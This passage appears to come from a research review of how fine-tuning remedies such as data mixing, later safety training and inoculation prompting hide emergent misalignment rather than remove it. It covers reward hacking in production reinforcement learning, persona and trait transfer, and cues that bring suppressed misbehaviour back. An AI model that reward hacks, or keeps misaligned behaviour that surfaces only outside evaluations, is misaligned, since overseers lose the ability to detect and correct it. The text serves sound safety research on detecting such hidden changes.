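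A sparse autoencoder can help researchers draw up the list. Bhalla and colleagues use one to identify concepts that differ reliably between the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset, before training a model on it. With this method they found that Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, made a model easier to manipulate into harmful answers. The same search on the reviewer's corrected replies would probably find praise, warmth and enthusiasm. It would be unlikely to find honesty about tax forms, because neither version of a reply about a business plan mentions tax forms.

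## Repairing or reframing the training: is the wider change removed or hidden?

Restricting a training step protects only what someone has thought to list. Other remedies instead change the training examples or the context in which the model sees them. Developers can mix good examples in with the bad ones, train on good behaviour afterwards, or add an instruction that makes the bad examples look expected. All three often reduce broad misbehaviour to nearly zero on ordinary tests. But when several studies later repeated the tests with prompts that resemble the training data, some of the misbehaviour usually came back.

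Most of this evidence comes from training on bad conduct, but a reviewer who flags flattery has the same problem. If the trained model seems as warm as before in a test, the training may have done no harm, or it may have made the model cold only in situations the test left out.

### How the remedies could work

Dilution mixes ordinary helpful conversations into the training data. Training on insecure code may make the model more careless in general, while the ordinary conversations counteract this. With enough of them, a general shift towards carelessness increases the total training loss. But the model can also fit both kinds of data by writing insecure code when a prompt looks like a coding task and behaving well otherwise.

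Later safety training also uses good examples to counteract the damage, but after it has happened. The inner-product formula implies that a good example repairs another behaviour only to the extent that the gradients for the two overlap. Training on conversations should therefore repair other conversations best, and may do less for tasks that look different.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) change the context of each bad training example by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, in front of it. They use this prompt to request the unwanted behaviour, for instance "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it after training. They propose that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general.

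The gradient shows how this could happen. Supervised fine-tuning raises a training token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word has probability 0.02, this factor is 0.98, but if the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1. The smaller update also occurs in a context that contains the instruction, so the model may tie what it learns to it.

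Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method independently, report on Anthropic's research blog that prompts which elicited a behaviour more strongly before training better protected the model against learning it. This fits the explanation, though they found an exception in a model that followed instructions poorly.

### What inoculation prevents

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematical problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model did both even when answering unrelated questions. When the instruction about Spanish was included during training, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. It learned the capitals less well than in ordinary training, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

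The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking, while the models kept the narrow behaviour. It even worked on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had caused misalignment without containing anything harmful. The instruction had to describe the problem. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

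*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation reduced misaligned answers on ordinary tests from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. But Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models fairly easily with other system prompts, including ones about writing code.

### Reward hacking in production training

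The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic, where Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 on models that had learned to reward hack in the company's production reinforcement learning. According to the account in *Conditional misalignment*, the models became misaligned well beyond the tasks on which they had learned to cheat.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the misalignment was gone.

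Inoculation prompting reduced the emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how the models would behave with the prompt restored. The method worked less well when the researchers added the prompt to finished episodes and then used them for supervised fine-tuning. Misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tasks.

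### Prompts that resemble the training data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested all three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked the same kinds of open-ended question with and without a cue from the training data. For example, in one dataset of harmless and poisonous recipes, every poisonous recipe contained fish, so the cued question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. For insecure code, the cue was a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

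| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | With a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | About 0% | 0.41% |
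| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | About 0% | 7.1% |

A model trained on a dataset that was 90% insecure code showed almost no misconduct on ordinary questions. When the cue was present, it misbehaved on topics beyond code, across the same range as models that had received no remedy. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching tendencies tied to a context, and that the remedies mostly undo the general shift.

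Later training left much less misbehaviour than mixing did. With the cue, the rate was 0.41%, still ten times the rate without it, so the repair hid some of the misbehaviour but removed most of it. In the control from the insecure-code experiments, an innocent reason for the request seemed to prevent the spread of misalignment. The teaching result complicates this, because GPT-4.1 still showed some misalignment when a question came with a similar teaching context. GPT-4o showed little, at 0.3%.

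The cues for inoculated models were harder to guess. After training on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After this training, the model was asked its name in the format of those questions. With no system prompt, it almost never answered "Hitler", compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, it nearly always answered "Hitler". Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. But results varied enormously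 between copies of the model, and training with a different inoculation prompt left a persona that returned only when the prompt was worded very similarly.

Both an instruction and its opposite worked as cues, perhaps because they share a subject. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring suppressed behaviour back if they produced activations similar to those from the inoculation context. Wording alone did not fully predict which prompts would do so.

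### When inoculation leaves less behind

Training a model on its own responses seems to reduce the wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for them. When they restored that instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite instructions no longer brought out any misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited, but Qwen3-32B did not.

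Reasoning in the training data helped too. After training on another model's answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. With answers from a reasoning model, the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and 3.1% when they kept it. Only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% can therefore be attributed to the reasoning text. The researchers suggest that reasoning works like further inoculation because it gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer.

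Both conditions hold in Anthropic's production training, which may be one reason inoculation worked well there. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that reward hacking has a weaker prior association with bad character than insecure code or a Nazi persona does.

A third way to leave less of the wider change behind is to show the model where the instruction does not apply. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that standard inoculation pairs every example with the same prompt, so the data give the model no evidence that the wanted behaviour should continue without that prompt, or that the unwanted behaviour should stop under a different prompt. They kept the inoculation prompt on the bad examples but gave the safe examples prompts that were ordinary, irrelevant or the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Safe examples made up only 5% of the data,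 and they repeated these until they filled 25% of the training positions.

Across five pairs of traits, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, this reduced it to about the level of a model trained only on safe examples. It also preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Sorting mistakes that put the inoculation prompt on safe examples did little harm, but those that gave bad examples an ordinary prompt taught the model to misbehave by default. The exact inoculation prompt still brought out the unwanted behaviour, by design.

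### Conditions without good examples or relevant instructions

Some of inoculation's apparent success comes from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) repeated seven published set-ups and added prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. In five of the seven, these irrelevant prompts also suppressed some of the behaviour the model would otherwise have shown after training. In three experiments on emergent misalignment, using one neutral system prompt in training and another in testing was enough to reduce the misalignment.

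They call this conditionalization, meaning that the model learns to associate a behaviour with any fixed feature of the training prompts, whatever the feature means. Conditionalization can suppress wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour. To reduce the effect, the researchers used multiple rewordings of the inoculation prompt, sometimes thousands. This often restored the wanted behaviour, but in most set-ups it also increased the unwanted behaviour. On insecure code, rewording removed all the benefit of inoculation.

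Riché and nielsrolf's experiments used small models with one training run per result, and irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect in the test with Spanish and capitals. They also think that successful inoculation mostly targets the unwanted trait. They couldn't say how much of the effect was conditionalization, so the published reductions are probably real but overestimated. They recommend adding a comparison model trained under an irrelevant prompt, and testing every model under a prompt that none of them saw in training.

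Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a model needs good examples to learn such a condition. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to answer inside a pair of tags, and every answer followed it. Saxena then asked the models general questions with and without that instruction.

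| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Without tags in the training data, 9.5% to 23.5% of answers were misaligned on the ordinary test. The tags were therefore enough to hide almost all of the change. Adding good medical examples without tags made little difference, and rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate for Qwen.

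For financial advice, misalignment depended less on the instruction. Qwen gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16.25% without it. Saxena suggests that finance overlaps more with general knowledge, which makes it harder for a model to keep the harmful advice separate. The study used eight questions and LoRA training throughout, so it doesn't establish how common such dependence is.

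### How good examples can strengthen a hidden effect

A condition may form without good examples, but adding them can also create one. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes bad examples that taught a model almost nothing until the researchers added good ones.

One experiment used subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated text. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered questions in German. A new student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. It answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on Michael's lists alone for as many steps did not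 have this effect.

Adding modern bird names had a similar effect in the experiment with old names described earlier. With 600 old names, all given to Michael, at most 10% of answers to Michael sounded nineteenth-century. After the researchers added 20,000 modern names given to other users, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 71.9%.

Inoculation prompting showed a smaller effect. When all 970 training examples were reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were reward hacking and the rest were the model's own good answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it was 4.5%. Fewer than 200 bad examples thus did more than 970, and an ordinary test would have missed it. (These are the highest rates that each run reached during training.)

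Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression model. Each bad example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a cue, such as the name Michael. Let $u$ be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and $v$ the part it attributes to the cue. With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ good ones, one can write the training problem as minimizing

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

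The first term is small when task and cue together account for the trait. Good examples contain the task without the trait, so they penalize attributing the trait to the task. The variable $q$ measures how similar the good examples are to the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ come from the penalty for changing the model. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a much larger feature of the text than a single name, so a small change in the task's weight is enough.

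Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the cue but not the task:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With the researchers' illustrative constants, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 bad examples, the formula gives:

| Good examples | Similarity $q$ | Share attributed to the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 3% |
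| 5,000 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |

Without good examples in training, the model links about 96% of the trait to the task. The trait then doesn't show on ordinary questions, because they don't ask for lists of numbers. When training includes good examples of the same task, the model links the trait to the cue instead.

In most of the experiments, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was higher when the good examples resembled the bad ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the good answers in the reward-hacking experiment with general instructions, the misalignment rate under that prompt fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With mathematical word problems, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with bad examples alone.

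The model does not explain some results. Gemma learned the German habit from 50,000 bad examples without any good ones, and with a simpler optimizer the habit didn't transfer at all. The experiments also used small models and almost always trained them with LoRA.

Saxena's models learned a condition from bad examples alone, which seems to contradict the regression. The regression could still fit this result if the tags were more prominent than a name, which is plausible because they appeared in every answer as well as every request. If $c$ were as small as $a$, at 50, Saxena's 1,247 medical examples would give the cue a share of 49% without any good examples. Neither study tested this possible explanation.

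In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the same bad examples were nearly harmless in one dataset but gave the model a hidden trait when included in another. Developers therefore can't show that a set of examples is safe by training a model on that set alone.

### A precise penalty may teach a precise condition

None of these studies trained on marked spans, but the regression suggests a risk in doing so. Suppose that all the reviewer's marks come from conversations about business plans, collected through one reviewing tool with one system prompt, while the rest of the training data contains similar replies without marks. From this contrast, the model could learn to associate the penalty with unwarranted praise, the topic of business plans or the tool's system prompt.

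If the model associates the feedback with unwarranted praise, it has learned what the reviewer wanted. If it associates the feedback with the system prompt, it may stop flattering users in the reviewing tool but continue everywhere else. Side effects could be limited to the same context. For example, the model might become cold towards users only when a prompt resembles the reviewer's conversations, and a general test of warmth would not detect the change.

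More precise marks could make this worse, because they leave more of the similar text unmarked. The effect would depend on how training treats that text. If the model is trained to imitate the unmarked text, or to match its old probabilities on it as Targeted Negative Training does, it gets contrasting examples. Unmarked text with a coefficient of zero provides no such examples, so any contrast has to come from other data.

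The reviewer wants the model to learn one condition, which is whether the praise is deserved. Contrasting examples help with that if they differ from the marked ones in little else. The experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest collecting marks under many system prompts and on many topics, and including unmarked praise of excellent business plans under the same prompts. Otherwise, the two groups may be easier to tell apart by prompt or topic than by the quality of the plan.

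### Testing for a hidden change

A test for hidden change has to compare the original model with the trained one, both with and without the cue. A cue can change any model's behaviour, and an instruction to be malicious obviously may. In this invented example, the figures are the share of upset users who get a cold reply:

| | Without the cue | With the cue | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
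| Original model | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Trained model | 11% | 40% | 29 points |

The change is one percentage point on the ordinary test and 26 points when the cue is present. The 25-point difference is the part that training made conditional on the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues note that someone without the training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching all possible prompts may be impractical. The reviewer has the marked conversations, so the obvious cues to try are their topic, format, system prompt and position in the reply. The test should also include opposite instructions, prompts that merely share a few words, and prompts that produce similar activations.

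The questions should cover unrelated tasks, including agentic ones, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found most of the remaining misalignment in agentic tasks. Training several copies of the model also helps, because in the Hitler persona experiment one prompt brought out the persona in 0% of answers from some copies and 90% from others. Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace these tests, because training that penalizes visible signs of misconduct can hide the misconduct without removing it.

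When a model's answers look normal, comparing activations can add evidence. Researchers can give the same prompts, with and without the cue, to the original model, the trained model and a copy trained on neutral data, then compare the models' activations along persona vectors for traits such as warmth. If the trained model's activations shift towards coldness only when the cue is present, researchers have a reason to test more prompts with the cue, though the shift alone doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed.

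Asking the model what changed may take less work. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried this on side effects that nobody had deliberately trained. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models and measured how much fine-tuning had changed each one's compliance with harmful requests. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own shift. At each layer, the adapter receives the original weights' output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs.

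For fine-tuned models that were not in its training, the adapter correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" 72.6% of the time with Qwen and 60.6% with Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%. When the kinds of harm were also absent from its training, the adapter scored 56.3% and 51.9%, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. Without the adapter, the models did worse than random guessing in most of these tests.

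Yoshida and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the models' activations. It was competitive with the adapter but could not write a description. Such self-reports could help a developer decide which models to test first. They are less promising for detecting hidden changes, because the researchers took the correct answers from standard safety benchmarks, which did not include cues from each model's training data. A model whose refusals weakened only when such a cue was present would have counted as unchanged.
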